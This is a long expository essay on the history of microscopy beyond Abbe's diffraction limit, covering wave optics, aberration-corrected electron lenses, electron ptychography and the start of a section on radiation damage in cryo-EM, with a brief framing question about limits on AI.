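# How microscopes got past the diffraction limit, and what that says about claimed limits on AI

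## Abbe's limit and the assumptions behind it

The diffraction limit is the finest repeating detail that a conventional light microscope can show. Because light is a wave, even a flawless lens turns a point of light in the specimen into a small blurred spot in the image, and details closer together than about half a wavelength merge. For visible light, that distance is roughly 200 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). An animal cell, at 10,000 nm or more, is easy to see. A typical virus measures about 100 nm and a protein about 10 nm, so a conventional light microscope can't show their structure.

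The German physicist Ernst Abbe published the limit in 1873, and textbooks still teach his argument. Some microscopes now show far finer detail than the limit allows, including some that use visible light and glass lenses. Each of them breaks an assumption in Abbe's derivation, usually an unstated one, and none depends on a mistake in his formula. Their history helps with a question that often comes up about artificial intelligence, which is whether a limit derived for a technology applies to the task itself or only to the current way of doing it.

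### Waves, lenses and blur

Wavelength is the distance from one crest of a wave to the next, and for visible light it runs from about 400 nm (violet) to 700 nm (red). The diagrams used in school optics leave wavelength out and show light as straight rays. In *Investigations in Optics, with special reference to the Spectroscope* (1879), the English physicist Lord Rayleigh pointed out that if light behaved this way, resolving power would have no limit and there would be no reason for a large telescope to resolve more than a small one. The advantage of large instruments can be explained only if the wavelength has a definite size.

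A wave spreads out when it passes through an opening, and it spreads more when the opening is narrower. This is called diffraction, and it happens in a lens because a lens is also an opening. Light from one point of the specimen passes through every part of the lens. The waves arrive in step at the centre of the image spot and fall out of step a short way off, where they cancel. This leaves a bright disc with faint rings around it, a pattern whose shape the astronomer George Airy calculated in 1835. The blurred spot that a microscope makes of a single point is called its point spread function. To measure its width, one images a fluorescent bead too small to resolve and takes the distance across the spot at half its peak brightness, as the instrument maker Edinburgh Instruments explains.

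The spot's minimum size depends on the wavelength and on how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. Microscopists describe the cone by the numerical aperture, NA = n sin α, where α is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of the material between specimen and lens (1 for air, 1.33 for water, about 1.5 for immersion oil). A sine cannot exceed 1, so a lens working in air has an NA below 1. Good oil lenses reach 1.4, and a few special ones go somewhat higher.

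One can also treat a specimen, like any picture, as a sum of coarse and fine striped patterns instead of a collection of points. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats per unit length, so stripes 500 nm apart have a spatial frequency of 2 per micrometre (μm, 1,000 nm). Finer detail has a higher spatial frequency. A lens acts as a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones.

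Much of modern biology relies on fluorescence. A fluorophore is a molecule that absorbs light of one colour and emits light of another. Researchers attach fluorophores to the protein they want to study, then illuminate the sample. If they use blue light, for example, they might filter out everything except the green light that comes back, so the labels appear bright against a dark background. Fluorophores emit independently of one another, so where two blurred spots overlap, their brightness adds.

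Light also arrives as photons, at random times. If a camera pixel collects N photons on average, repeated counts vary by about √N, a variation called shot noise. For 100 photons, the shot noise is 10, or ten per cent of the signal; for 10,000 it is 100, or one per cent.

Resolution is the smallest distance at which an observer can tell two similar objects apart. Localization precision is the uncertainty in the measured position of one isolated object, and it can be far smaller. Suppose a single molecule makes a spot with a standard deviation of 80 nm, and the camera collects 400 photons from it with no stray light. Averaging the positions of all 400 photons gives the molecule's position with a standard error of 80/√400 = 4 nm. This precision is little help if a second molecule 50 nm away glows at the same time, because the observer cannot tell which molecule each photon came from.

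### The grating argument

Abbe arrived at his limit while working on the manufacture of microscope lenses. *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* (1873) describes how he and Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena set out to design lenses by calculation, where makers had relied on trial and error. He needed to know how wide a cone of light to design for, and he could not work this out from existing theory. So he compared lenses of very different focal length and aperture on the same specimens. The outlines of anything larger than about 0.01 mm looked equally good through all of them, but finer detail was always clearer through lenses that took in a wider cone, whatever the magnification. Focusing faults could not explain this, so he looked for the cause in how the specimen affects the light.

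His model specimen is a grating, a set of parallel lines a distance d apart, lit from below by light of one colour. Waves spread out from each gap between the lines. Waves from neighbouring gaps reinforce each other only in directions where one has travelled a whole number of wavelengths farther than the other. In modern notation, for light that arrives straight along the axis of the microscope, those directions satisfy

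n d sin θ = mλ, with m = 0, ±1, ±2 and so on.

The light therefore leaves the grating as separate beams, called orders. The zeroth order continues in the light's original direction. The first orders leave on either side of it at an angle θ given by sin θ = λ/(nd), so a finer grating spreads them farther apart.

Suppose that only order zero gets into the lens. A single beam lights the image evenly and carries no trace of the lines. Let in a first order as well, and the two beams cross in the image and interfere, making bright and dark stripes with the spacing of the grating, suitably magnified. The lens must therefore collect at least two orders. With light along the axis, the first order enters only if its angle is no greater than α, which gives

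d ≥ λ/(n sin α) = λ/NA.

Now tilt the illumination until order zero only just enters at one edge of the lens. The first order on the other side can lean as far as the opposite edge, so that the condition becomes n d (sin α + sin α) ≥ λ, or

d ≥ λ/(2NA).

For green light of 500 nm and a lens with a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.4, the smallest visible spacing is 357 nm with axial light and 179 nm with oblique light. No spatial frequency above 2NA/λ, here 5.6 repeats per μm, gets through the lens. Abbe also tried tilting the specimen instead of the light, but this gained nothing.

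Abbe also tested the mechanism directly. With the eyepiece removed, an observer looking down the tube sees the diffraction orders as separate patches of light just above the objective lens. Abbe blocked some of them with small diaphragms, put the eyepiece back and examined the image. His specimens were rulings with known spacings of 0.002 to 0.03 mm, scratched in glass or cut into silver films. When he blocked all the diffracted light, a ruling of about 100 lines per millimetre looked uniform at every magnification, although its outer edge stayed sharp. Fine detail returned when he let two orders through.

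When Abbe let through diffraction orders that were not neighbours, skipping one between them, the image showed lines twice as fine as the real ones. He placed a grating that really was twice as fine beside the first in the same field of view, and the two looked the same. Crossed gratings produced sets of diagonal lines that were not ruled on them. Abbe concluded that an image of fine structure corresponds reliably only to the orders that formed it, and that two different specimens look identical if the lens misses the orders in which they differ. Microscopists of the day argued over the hexagons on the shell of the diatom *Pleurosigma angulatum*, a single-celled alga that served as a standard test object. Abbe said that the hexagons followed mathematically from the interference of seven beams, and that no microscope could show whether the shell had bumps, pits or something else.

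### From Verdet to Rayleigh

Before Abbe, the French physicist Émile Verdet wrote in 1869 that opticians could not keep improving their instruments indefinitely by removing lens faults, because diffraction would remain. His claim covered microscopes, though he did the calculations for telescopes. Credit is hard to assign throughout this field. The historical survey *Resolution enhancement techniques in microscopy* (2013) found many cases of reinvention and independent discovery.

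Abbe's 56-page article of 1873 contains no formulas in mathematical notation. He states in words that the smallest spacing a microscope can resolve is the wavelength divided by the sine of half the aperture angle, or half that with the most oblique light. He left the proofs for a longer paper.

Hermann von Helmholtz supplied a proof in 1874, having finished his work before he saw Abbe's. His paper, translated as *On the Limits of the Optical Capacity of the Microscope*, uses a theorem of Lagrange's, which he extended to wide angles, to show that the beam leaving the eyepiece narrows as magnification increases. Past a magnification of about 265, the observer is in effect looking through a hole less than 1.89 mm wide, and diffraction begins to show. Helmholtz checked this by viewing a fine grating through pierced cards, and found the view noticeably worse through a hole of 1.72 mm. He calculated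 a limit of λ/(2 sin α), where λ is the wavelength in the medium around the specimen. For a wavelength of 550 nm and the widest possible cone of light in air, that is 275 nm.

Helmholtz called diffraction an "impassable limit" to microscopic vision. Czapski, in *Leistungsfähigkeit des Mikroskops*, later insisted that Helmholtz had not meant to predict how far anyone might improve the microscope. That reading seems a little generous, given the word "impassable".

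Abbe's argument did not cover objects that glow. A grating lit from below divides one wave into beams that stay in step with each other, but the points of a glowing object emit independently, so there are no orders for the lens to collect. In *On the Theory of Optical Images, with Special Reference to the Microscope* (1896), Rayleigh returned to treating the object as points. Suppose two glowing points are a distance e apart. Light from one can reach the centre of the other's image through either edge of the lens, and the two paths differ in length by 2e sin α. When the difference is one wavelength, the waves from across the lens largely cancel there, and the first point hardly brightens the centre of the second point's image. This happens at e = λ/(2 sin α), the same distance Abbe found. Rayleigh credited Helmholtz with the same approach, though Helmholtz had expected the effects of diffraction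 to vanish for points that shine independently. They do not vanish, so an ordinary fluorescence microscope is subject to the same limit.

### When two points count as separate

A lens passes no contrast from a grating with a spatial frequency above 2NA/λ, but there is no such sharp cutoff for telling two points apart. As the points get closer, their spots overlap more and the dip in brightness between them gets shallower, so someone has to choose how deep the dip must be for the points to count as resolved. Rayleigh himself called this "a question of degree".

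Under Rayleigh's own rule, from the 1870s, two points are resolved when the centre of one spot falls on the first dark ring of the other. Lumen Learning's *Limits of Resolution* gives the smallest resolvable angle for an opening of diameter D as 1.22λ/D. For a microscope, the smallest resolvable distance is 0.61λ/NA, or 218 nm for the lens in the example above. Florida State University puts the dip between the two peaks at 26.5 per cent. The human eye, the usual detector in Rayleigh's day, can see a dip of that size.

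The physicist Arthur Schuster objected in 1904 that Rayleigh's criterion made an instrument's resolution depend on its user's eyesight. He wanted the two central discs completely separate, which doubles Rayleigh's distance to 436 nm. In 1916 C. M. Sparrow chose a distance about a fifth shorter than Rayleigh's, around 170 nm, at which the dip just disappears and the top of the combined spot is flat. The resolution of one lens with one colour of light therefore ranges from 170 to 436 nm, depending on the convention. Even Sparrow's figure is not a physical limit, because a flat-topped spot is wider than the spot of a single point and a good enough measurement can detect the difference.

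All three conventions assume an image without noise, but near the limit noise strongly affects what can be resolved, because contrast fades well before the cutoff. If a specimen has smooth fluorescent stripes 200 nm apart, the example lens keeps only about 4 per cent of their contrast. With an average of 100 photons per measurement, the brightest places give about 104 and the darkest about 96, and shot noise of 10 hides the difference. With an average of 10,000 photons through the same lens, the counts are 10,400 and 9,600 against noise of 100, and the stripes show clearly.

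### What the derivation takes for granted

Abbe's limit follows correctly from its assumptions, but it is a conditional limit because at least one of them can be changed in practice. A fundamental limit would follow from physical law or logic for every method of attempting the task. Abbe stated some of his assumptions, and other people noticed the rest only decades later.

Abbe stated explicitly that the limit depends on the wavelength of the light. He pointed out that photographic plates respond to shorter waves than the eye does, so the same lens can record structures finer by a ratio of 3 to 2. He did not envisage a larger gain from shorter wavelengths. Electrons, with wavelengths many thousands of times shorter than those of light, were not yet known.

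Abbe also wrote that no means would take even an immersion lens appreciably beyond the equivalent of a full half-sphere of light in air, which is a numerical aperture (NA) of about 1. His resolution limit of half the wavelength of blue light assumes this maximum. He added that the best microscopes had already reached that limit on the finest diatoms and on Nobert's ruled test plates. His formula still holds, but modern oil lenses have an NA of 1.4, so they show detail 1.4 times finer than he thought anyone would see.

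Near the end of the article, Abbe also made a general reservation. He regarded the capacity of the microscope as exhausted unless factors came into play "entirely outside the scope of the theory". People now quote that careful clause as foresight, but he was less cautious in the rest of the sentence, where he claimed that no microscope had ever shown, or ever would show, anything real in a specimen that a normal eye could not make out at a sharp magnification of 800. By 1878 he was even less cautious. In his chapter of Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues' *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung*, he expected better glass and better-corrected lenses, but warned that more radical efforts would fail because of limits set by the nature of things.

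In 1880 Abbe also excluded specimens that shine by themselves from his theory, which covered only those that diffract light. He wrote that this restriction had no practical importance as long as there were no "microscopic fireflies". Fluorophores roughly fit that description. The exclusion as Abbe meant it was a mistake, because Rayleigh's argument shows that glowing points blur just as much. But unlike ruled lines in glass, fluorophores can be switched off and on, which turned out to matter a great deal.

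The remaining assumptions are ones that Abbe used without stating, or nearly so.

Abbe's argument considers only far-field light, which travels many wavelengths from the specimen to the lens. When the lines of a grating are closer together than a certain spacing, the light carrying their detail stays at the surface as an evanescent wave, which decays exponentially within a fraction of a wavelength. A lens at the usual distance doesn't receive this light. In 1928, E. H. Synge proposed placing a probe in this region near the surface, called the near field.

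Abbe also assumed that every part of the specimen receives the same amount of light, although he carefully varied the light's direction. If the light is patterned instead, its pattern mixes with the specimen's, and some detail beyond the cutoff reappears at lower frequencies that the lens can pass.

Abbe's limit depends on the assumption that the specimen's response is proportional to the illumination, so that doubling the light in doubles the light out. That is a safe assumption for lines ruled in glass under a lamp. It fails for fluorophores under strong light, because a molecule can emit only so fast and because a second beam can force it to stay dark. In 1994, Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann based a proposal on this nonlinear response.

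Abbe, Helmholtz and Rayleigh also assumed that all the details of a specimen send out light at the same time. Two points 50 nm apart blur together if they shine at once. If they shine at different times, each makes a separate blur, and what matters is how precisely each point can be located. This localization precision improves with every photon.

The last assumption is that the observer has no prior knowledge of the specimen. Abbe came close to saying so when he argued that one may infer from the image alone only that the specimen has whatever structure is necessary and sufficient to produce the diffraction orders that the lens collected. An observer who already knows that the specimen consists of exactly two points, or of a few bright threads on black, can rule out most of the alternatives and infer more. Helmholtz allowed that objects below the limit might now and then be "half seen, half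 guessed at", though he did not think that anyone could recognize them safely that way.

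## Electron microscopes and the sixty-year wait for corrected lenses

By Abbe's formula, a shorter wavelength shows finer detail, and electrons have far shorter wavelengths than visible light. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that every moving particle behaves as a wave, with wavelength

λ = h/p,

where h is Planck's constant and p is the particle's momentum. An electron microscope accelerates electrons through a high voltage to give them a large momentum. At 200 kilovolts (kV), a common setting, the wavelength is about 2.5 picometres (pm, thousandths of a nanometre). An atom is about 100 pm across, a distance also called an ångström (Å). With the numerical aperture of a good oil lens, 1.4, Abbe's formula would put the limit at 0.9 pm, roughly a hundredth of an atom. No electron lens has come near that, because electron lenses are very poor lenses.

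### The first instruments

The German engineer Ernst Ruska built the first electron microscope before he had heard of de Broglie's waves. In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy* (1986), he described joining Max Knoll's group in Berlin as a student in 1928. The group was improving the cathode-ray oscillograph, which traces fast electrical signals on a screen with a beam of electrons. To get a small, bright spot, they focused the beam with a short coil of wire. Hans Busch, in Jena, had calculated that such a coil acts on electrons as a convex glass lens acts on light, with a focal length that depends on the current. Busch had only old measurements to test his theory against, and they fit it poorly. Ruska thought this might be why Busch never tried to form an image with a coil.

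By 1929 Ruska had sharp images of a hole 0.3 mm wide. In April 1931 he put two coils in a row, so that the second magnified the image from the first, for a total magnification of 14.4. The beam burnt his platinum and molybdenum grids to cinders. That summer he and Knoll avoided the words "electron microscope" in public because they did not want to be accused of showmanship.

Ruska and Knoll had hoped that electrons were extremely small. When Ruska heard about de Broglie's theory in the summer of 1931, he was disappointed that a wavelength would limit resolution again. Then he worked out the wavelength, which was about five orders of magnitude shorter than that of light. In 1932 he and Knoll put the wavelength for 75 kV, about 4.3 pm, into Abbe's formula λ/NA, with the aperture of 0.02 radian that they had been using, and got a resolution of 2.2 Å. Most experts thought this was unrealistic.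 Ruska's next instrument, finished in late 1933, magnified 12,000 times, more than any light microscope. But the calculation had left out the faults of the lenses, and it took another four decades for anyone to reach 2.2 Å.

### Scherzer's theorem

The most important fault was spherical aberration, in which rays passing far from the axis of a lens focus at a different distance than rays near it. In a magnetic lens, the outer rays always bend too much. Light microscopes have the same problem, and Abbe dealt with it by pairing a converging lens with a diverging one that has the opposite error. Electron microscopes could not use this remedy because, as Urban explains in *A short history of aberration-corrected electron optics*, nobody can make a diverging lens from round magnetic fields.

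In 1936, the German theoretical physicist Otto Scherzer proved that spherical and chromatic aberration are unavoidable in any electron lens that is rotationally symmetric (round), has fields that do not change with time, and contains no space charge, meaning electric charge in the path of the beam (Rose and Wan, 2005, *Aberration Correction in Electron Microscopy*). In chromatic aberration, electrons of different energies focus at different distances. Mirrors fall outside the theorem because they reverse the electrons' direction.

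Designers measure spherical aberration by a coefficient, Cs, which is a length and typically about a millimetre. A ray at an angle α to the axis misses the focus by about Csα³. To calculate Cs, one adds up contributions from every point along the axis. Scherzer found a way to write these contributions as squares, as Rose (2002), in *Correction of Aberrations*, recounts. In outline,

Cs = ∫ (A₁² + A₂² + …) dz,

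where z is the distance along the axis and the A terms depend on the lens field and the path of the electron. A sum of squares cannot be negative. Whatever the shape of the coil, Cs is positive, and a second round lens can only add to it.

The physical reason is that electric and magnetic potentials in empty space obey Laplace's equation, so they can have a maximum or minimum only at a boundary, such as the surface of an electrode or a magnet pole. In a round lens, the field along the axis determines the field everywhere else, so a designer cannot separately weaken the outer zone, which always focuses too strongly.

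Cs could in principle be positive but tiny. In 1959 W. Tretner calculated the smallest value a round lens could have under practical constraints, and it was still too large for a microscope to resolve detail below 1 Å at 200 to 300 kV.

One can reduce the blur by accepting a narrower cone of rays, but then diffraction gets worse. Spherical aberration contributes a blur of about Csα³ and diffraction one of about λ/α. The two are equal when α = (λ/Cs)^¼, and each is then (Csλ³)^¼. A fuller calculation, which treats the aberration as a shift in the phase of the wave, gives

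d = 0.66 (Csλ³)^¼.

For a good uncorrected lens with Cs = 1.2 mm, or 1.2 × 10⁹ pm, at 200 kV,

d = 0.66 × (1.2 × 10⁹ × 2.5³)^¼ pm = 0.66 × 370 pm ≈ 2.4 Å.

A resolution of 2.4 Å is about a hundred electron wavelengths. The electron lens resolves best when it accepts a cone with a half-angle well under one degree, whereas an oil lens for light accepts rays from nearly every direction in front of it and resolves less than half a wavelength. This mattered because 2.4 Å is slightly too coarse to separate individual atoms in most solids.

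Because d varies with the fourth root of Cs, halving d by improving a round lens requires a Cs sixteen times smaller. Shortening the wavelength helps more, and some laboratories did this by building microscopes that ran at a million volts or more. But fast electrons knock atoms out of the specimen. Rose and Wan put the threshold for this between 100 and 300 kV for most materials.

### Correctors that worked without helping

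In a 1947 paper, Scherzer went through the conditions of his theorem and considered how to get around them. The biographical poster *Otto Scherzer* summarizes the options: use lenses that are not round, put charge in the beam's path (on a thin foil, for example), vary the fields at high frequency, or add a mirror. He favoured non-round lenses and designed a corrector based on them. The theoretical solution therefore came eleven years after the theorem, and making it work took another fifty years.

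Rose (2013) gives a first-hand account of those years in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy*. R. Seeliger started building Scherzer's corrector in 1948 and tested it for about five years. He showed that it produced negative spherical aberration, as intended, but the microscope's resolution did not improve because mechanical and electrical instability blurred the image more than the lens did. In the 1950s G. Möllenstedt tried the same corrector with a very wide cone of illumination, 0.02 radian, which made spherical aberration by far the largest fault. Switching on the correction then improved the resolution about sevenfold. This demonstrated the principle, although the wide cone had first made the image much worse.

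Silcox, in *The Emergence of Aberration Correctors for Electron Lenses*, recalls that the Siemens microscope he used in 1961 resolved 15 Å. That is about 400 times the wavelength of its electrons, 0.037 Å, and far coarser than the limit uncorrected lenses imposed, so even a perfect corrector would not have improved its resolution. There was also plenty of useful work to do at 15 Å, such as studying defects in metals.

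At first, correctors still failed to improve resolution, even on better microscopes. In 1964, J. H. M. Deltrap cancelled the spherical aberration of a probe-forming lens but gained no resolution. From 1972, Albert Crewe and V. Beck spent six years in Chicago working on a corrector for the scanning transmission electron microscope (STEM), which focuses the beam to a fine spot and sweeps it across the specimen. They never found the right settings. In the same period, Scherzer's own group in Darmstadt built a more elaborate corrector and became the first to correct spherical and chromatic aberration together. The image still got no sharper, and the project ended when Scherzer died in 1982.

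Rose blames several failings for this record. The microscopes were not stable enough, and their builders had underestimated disturbances from the surroundings. The builders also could not measure the alignment precisely, or measure and remove the leftover aberrations before the system drifted. That last task is very hard by hand, because a corrector has many elements and adjusting one upsets the others. Silcox thought success almost certainly had to wait for computers, both to simulate the electron paths and to control the currents. Scherzer gave a different explanation in 1978, telling a congress that resolution was "clearly limited by the unavailability of the necessary funds". He had a point, but funders had seen three decades of correctors fail to improve a microscope, and by the end of the 1980s agencies around the world were refusing to pay for more.

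By then, many microscopists had concluded that it would be easier to take a flawed image and correct it afterwards. Dennis Gabor had invented holography in the 1940s for this purpose.

### The two designs that succeeded

Joachim Zach and Maximilian Haider achieved the first real gain in 1995, in a low-voltage scanning microscope. Silcox remembers Zach showing him every aberration he had heard of and some that were new to him, then correcting them one by one on a working instrument.

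For high-resolution transmission microscopes, Harald Rose had published a simpler design in 1990. It uses two hexapoles, each a ring of six magnetic poles, alternately north and south, around the beam. A hexapole distorts a round beam towards a triangle. Two round lenses between the hexapoles project an inverted, same-size image of the first onto the second, so that the second undoes the triangular distortion. A weaker effect remains, because an electron that shifts sideways in the first part of a hexapole passes through a slightly different field in the rest of it. This adds a deflection away from the axis that is equal in all directions and grows as the cube of the distance from the axis. The added deflection is spherical aberration with the opposite sign to that of the main lens. It grows with the square of the hexapole strength, which the operator adjusts until the two aberrations cancel.

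Haider, Rose and Knut Urban got money for the project from the Volkswagen Foundation in 1991. In July 1997 their 200 kV microscope produced its first images of the atoms in gallium arsenide. The corrector had improved the microscope's resolution from 2.4 Å to about 1.2 Å, and they published the result in 1998.

Ondrej Krivanek took the other route in Cambridge, with an improved version of Deltrap's corrector. It uses octupoles, which have eight poles and exert a force that grows as the cube of the distance from the axis, as does the error they correct. An octupole pushes electrons outwards in some directions and inwards in others, so quadrupoles, which have four poles, first squeeze the beam into a narrow line that passes only through regions where the octupole pushes outwards. A second octupole corrects the perpendicular direction, and a third removes the remaining fourfold distortion. In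 1998, Krivanek used this arrangement to make the first genuine improvement to the resolution of a STEM.

Neither design contradicts Scherzer's theorem, because both correctors use fields that are not round. Nobody has built a round, static, charge-free electron lens without spherical aberration.

Once spherical aberration was corrected, chromatic aberration set the limit. Rose and Wan report that a corrected 200 kV microscope routinely reached 1.2 Å, and about 0.7 Å with a monochromator, a filter that narrows the range of electron energies. In 2003 the US Department of Energy funded a project called TEAM (Transmission Electron Aberration-corrected Microscope), with a target of 0.5 Å. The project met its target in 2009, at 300 kV, after its engineers had also made the microscope itself more stable.

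### Ptychography

The people who had hoped to correct images by calculation did not succeed in the 1990s, but their approach worked in the 2010s. Electron ptychography, which Walter Hoppe proposed in the 1960s, doesn't need a lens to form the image. The microscope focuses its beam to a small spot on the specimen, and a detector records the whole diffraction pattern. The spot then moves by less than its own width, and the detector records another pattern. This is repeated at thousands of positions.

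In Abbe's grating experiment, each diffraction order was a single beam. Here the incoming electrons form a cone, so each order spreads into a disc, and neighbouring discs overlap on the detector. Where they overlap, their waves interfere, and the brightness depends on their phase difference. The detector measures only brightness, and a single pattern is usually not enough to work out the phases. But moving the spot changes the interference in a predictable way, which supplies the missing phase information.

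A computer starts with guesses at the specimen and the beam. It repeatedly calculates the pattern that each beam position should produce, compares it with the recorded one and adjusts both guesses to reduce the mismatch. Because the illuminated spots overlap, the guess for each part of the specimen has to fit several patterns at once. The calculation also solves for the beam's shape, so it can allow for lens aberrations that a corrector would otherwise have to remove. The resolution then depends on the widest angle at which the detector still picks up a useful signal, regardless of the lens's aperture.

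For a long time no detector was good enough to record both the intensely bright centre of the pattern and the very faint wide-angle signal before the specimen drifted. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep sub-Ångstrom imaging of 2D materials with a high dynamic range detector*, used a detector they had developed at Cornell University. It can register both a single electron and signals a million times stronger, and takes less than a millisecond per pattern. Their specimen was a single layer of molybdenum disulphide, and they used only 80 kV to avoid knocking atoms out of it. Under those conditions, conventional imaging has a resolution limit of λ/(2α) = 0.98 Å. Ptychography reached 0.39 Å because it used electrons scattered well outside the cone of the lens.

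As a test, Jiang and colleagues laid one sheet over another at an angle of 6.8 degrees, so that atoms in the two sheets appeared side by side at many different separations. They could still see a slight dip between two atoms that measured 0.42 Å apart. Their model of the sheets put that pair at 0.36 Å, which gives some idea of how far to trust distances near the limit. Collecting electrons at still wider angles helped little, because so few scatter that far. The constraint had become the number of electrons that the specimen could withstand. (Biological specimens withstand far fewer, and neither correctors nor ptychography alters that.)

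This method worked only for specimens a few nanometres thick. In anything thicker, an electron scatters several times and the beam changes shape on its way through. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations*, therefore treated the specimen as a stack of thin slices and calculated the beam's passage through each in turn. They imaged a 21 nm thick crystal of praseodymium scandate at 300 kV, divided it into 42 slices for the calculation, and found detail down to 0.23 Å.

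| Microscope | Wavelength (pm) | Finest detail (pm) | Detail in wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscope, oil lens | 500,000 | 179,000 | 0.36 |
| Siemens, 100 kV, 1961 | 3.7 | 1,500 | about 400 |
| Uncorrected, 200 kV | 2.5 | 240 | about 100 |
| Hexapole corrector, 200 kV, 1997 | 2.5 | 120 | about 50 |
| TEAM, 300 kV, 2009 | 2.0 | 50 | 25 |
| Ptychography, 80 kV, 2018 | 4.2 | 39 | 9 |
| Ptychography, 300 kV, 2021 | 2.0 | 23 | 12 |

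Laboratories measure "finest detail" in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. PARADIM (2026), the research facility at Cornell where much of this work took place, says that the physicist Richard Feynman once asked for electron microscopes a hundred times better than those of his day, which resolved 10 Å. It credits the Cornell physicist David Muller with providing one, though his resolution of about 0.2 Å is closer to a fiftyfold improvement.

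### Blur from the atoms themselves

Even the best electron microscopes are therefore about ten wavelengths short of the resolution their wavelength would allow. Closing that gap would gain very little for crystals at room temperature, because heat keeps the atoms moving. Chen and colleagues compared the width of the praseodymium atoms in their image with that of a motionless atom, and the extra blur came to 0.28 Å. X-ray measurements of the same material show that heat alone accounts for 0.23 Å. The squares of independent blurs add, so the microscope contributed √(0.28² − 0.23²) = 0.16 Å.

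Atomic vibration reduces the contrast of fine detail gradually, rather than cutting it off sharply as a lens aperture does. It multiplies the contrast of a pattern with spacing d by exp(−2π²σ²/d²), where σ is the standard deviation of the atoms' displacement. A blur 0.23 Å (23 pm) wide at half its height corresponds to a σ of 9.8 pm. A pattern with a spacing of 23 pm then keeps about 3 per cent of its contrast, but one with half that spacing keeps less than a millionth. Detecting the finer pattern above the shot noise would take more than a billion times as many electrons as detecting the coarser one.

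Yang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging thick objects with deep-sub-angstrom resolution and deep-sub-picometer precision*, list later resolution records of 39 pm for 2018, 23 pm for 2021 and 14 pm for 2023. Their own results, 16 to 18 pm, don't beat the 2023 record, but they come from crystals 60 to 85 nm thick, several times the usual maximum. They managed this by letting the calculated aberrations vary as the beam moves and by filtering out electrons that had lost energy in the specimen. They also cite a result of 41 pm from a microscope with no corrector. At least for thin specimens, a good detector and enough computing can now give finer resolution than the TEAM project achieved with some of the best corrected lenses ever made.

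Cooling the specimen reduces the vibration. *Multislice Hollow Ptychography for Simultaneous Atomic-Layer-Resolved 3D Structural Imaging and Spectroscopy* (2025) simulated crystals at 300, 90 and 4 kelvin (K), and the colder ones gave a clearer separation of atomic layers in depth. Cooling is harder in practice. In *Helium-Cooled Cryogenic STEM Imaging and Ptychography for Atomic-Scale Study of Low-Temperature Phases*, Schnitzer, Palos and colleagues (2026) obtained ptychographic images at about 20 K, but the specimen drifted by 0.8 to 3.3 Å every second while helium flowed through the equipment. A ptychographic scan took about ten seconds, long enough for the specimen to drift by the width of several atoms, so the software had to correct for the movement. They aimed to study states of matter that exist only in the cold, and did not set a resolution record. Cooling cannot remove the blur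 entirely, because quantum mechanics leaves atoms with some motion even at absolute zero.

Other groups have started to measure the vibration instead of trying to get rid of it. Zhang, Ahammed and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-by-atom Imaging of Moiré Phasons using Electron Ptychography*, stacked two layers of tungsten diselenide with a twist of a few degrees. Theorists had predicted slow sliding vibrations, called phasons, along the boundaries between well-aligned patches. Phasons have too little energy for spectroscopy to detect them at atomic resolution. The team's images had a resolution finer than 15 pm, so they could fit an ellipse to each atom and estimate how far it moved in each direction. The ellipses at the boundaries were longer and lay along them, as the theory predicts.

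The size of the motion is less certain than its pattern. In one specimen, the tungsten atoms moved an average of 6.0 pm in the well-aligned patches and 6.8 pm near where the two layers sit directly on top of each other. A simulation gave 5.5 and 5.6 pm, a much smaller difference. Zhang and colleagues put the random error of each average at 0.2 pm, plus 1 to 2 pm of uncertainty for the image as a whole. They found that simulated images with uniform vibration did not reproduce the pattern, so the fitting procedure is unlikely to have created it.

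An average width cannot show whether neighbouring atoms move together. Each electron passes through the specimen so quickly that the atoms are effectively frozen, but different electrons encounter different arrangements of atoms, and the detector adds up all their patterns. Earlier reconstructions mostly looked for a single arrangement, so the faint background that moving atoms produce was a nuisance. In *Electron ptychography reveals correlated lattice vibrations at atomic resolution*, Gladyshev, Haas and colleagues (2026) instead fit several arrangements at once and then look for atoms whose displacements are correlated.

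They applied this to a crystal of boron nitride about 15 nm thick, with ten arrangements, at a resolution of 48 pm. From the displacements, temperature and atomic masses, they calculated vibration frequencies that agree with neutron measurements, using only a few cubic nanometres of material. The arrangements come out in no particular order, so they do not show how the motion unfolds over time. In tests on simulated silicon, where the right answer was known, the method recovered the directions of the joint movements almost perfectly but underestimated their strength by about a quarter.

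## Radiation damage and cryo-electron microscopy

The sharpest images from corrected lenses and ptychography show crystals and thin sheets of hard, inorganic material. For decades, nobody could see the atoms in a protein with an electron microscope. In the 1970s, Beer and others reported after a workshop that commercial microscopes routinely resolved 2 to 4 Å on certain stable crystals, while no one had seen biologically significant detail finer than about 20 Å. Better lenses would not have helped, because the electrons that form the image also break the molecule's bonds. A protein falls apart before enough electrons have passed through it to show its atoms.

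### How electrons destroy a protein

An electron can scatter from an atom elastically, changing direction without losing energy, or inelastically, leaving some energy behind. Elastic scattering forms the image. At the usual 100 to 300 kV, inelastic scattering is about three times as likely as elastic scattering, according to *Radiation damage in single-particle cryo-electron microscopy* (Karuppasamy, Karimi Nejadasl and colleagues, 2011). Each inelastic scattering event deposits 20 electronvolts on average, and a few electronvolts are enough to break a chemical bond.

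*Cryo-electron tomography related radiation-damage parameters for individual-molecule 3D structure determination* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the damage into stages. First, electrons from the beam ionize atoms and break bonds. The resulting free radicals, fragments with an unpaired electron, then migrate and react with other molecules. Finally, hydrogen gas from these reactions collects into bubbles that deform the whole specimen.

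Microscopists measure exposure as fluence, the number of electrons that pass through each square ångström of the specimen. As fluence rises, fine detail disappears first. Patwardhan, Henderson and Russo (2025), in *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM*, describe the disorder by a quantity B, which crystallographers also use for thermal vibration. It equals 8π²σ², where σ is the atoms' displacement, so the earlier formula for the contrast that vibrating atoms leave in a pattern of spacing d becomes

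exp(−B/4d²).

For electrons at 300 kV, B rises by about 5 Å² for each electron per square ångström. After 20 electrons/Å², B is 100 Å², which corresponds to a displacement of about 1.1 Å. The amplitude that survives is

exp(−100/36) ≈ 6 per cent at 3 Å, and

exp(−100/16) ≈ 0.2 per cent at 2 Å.

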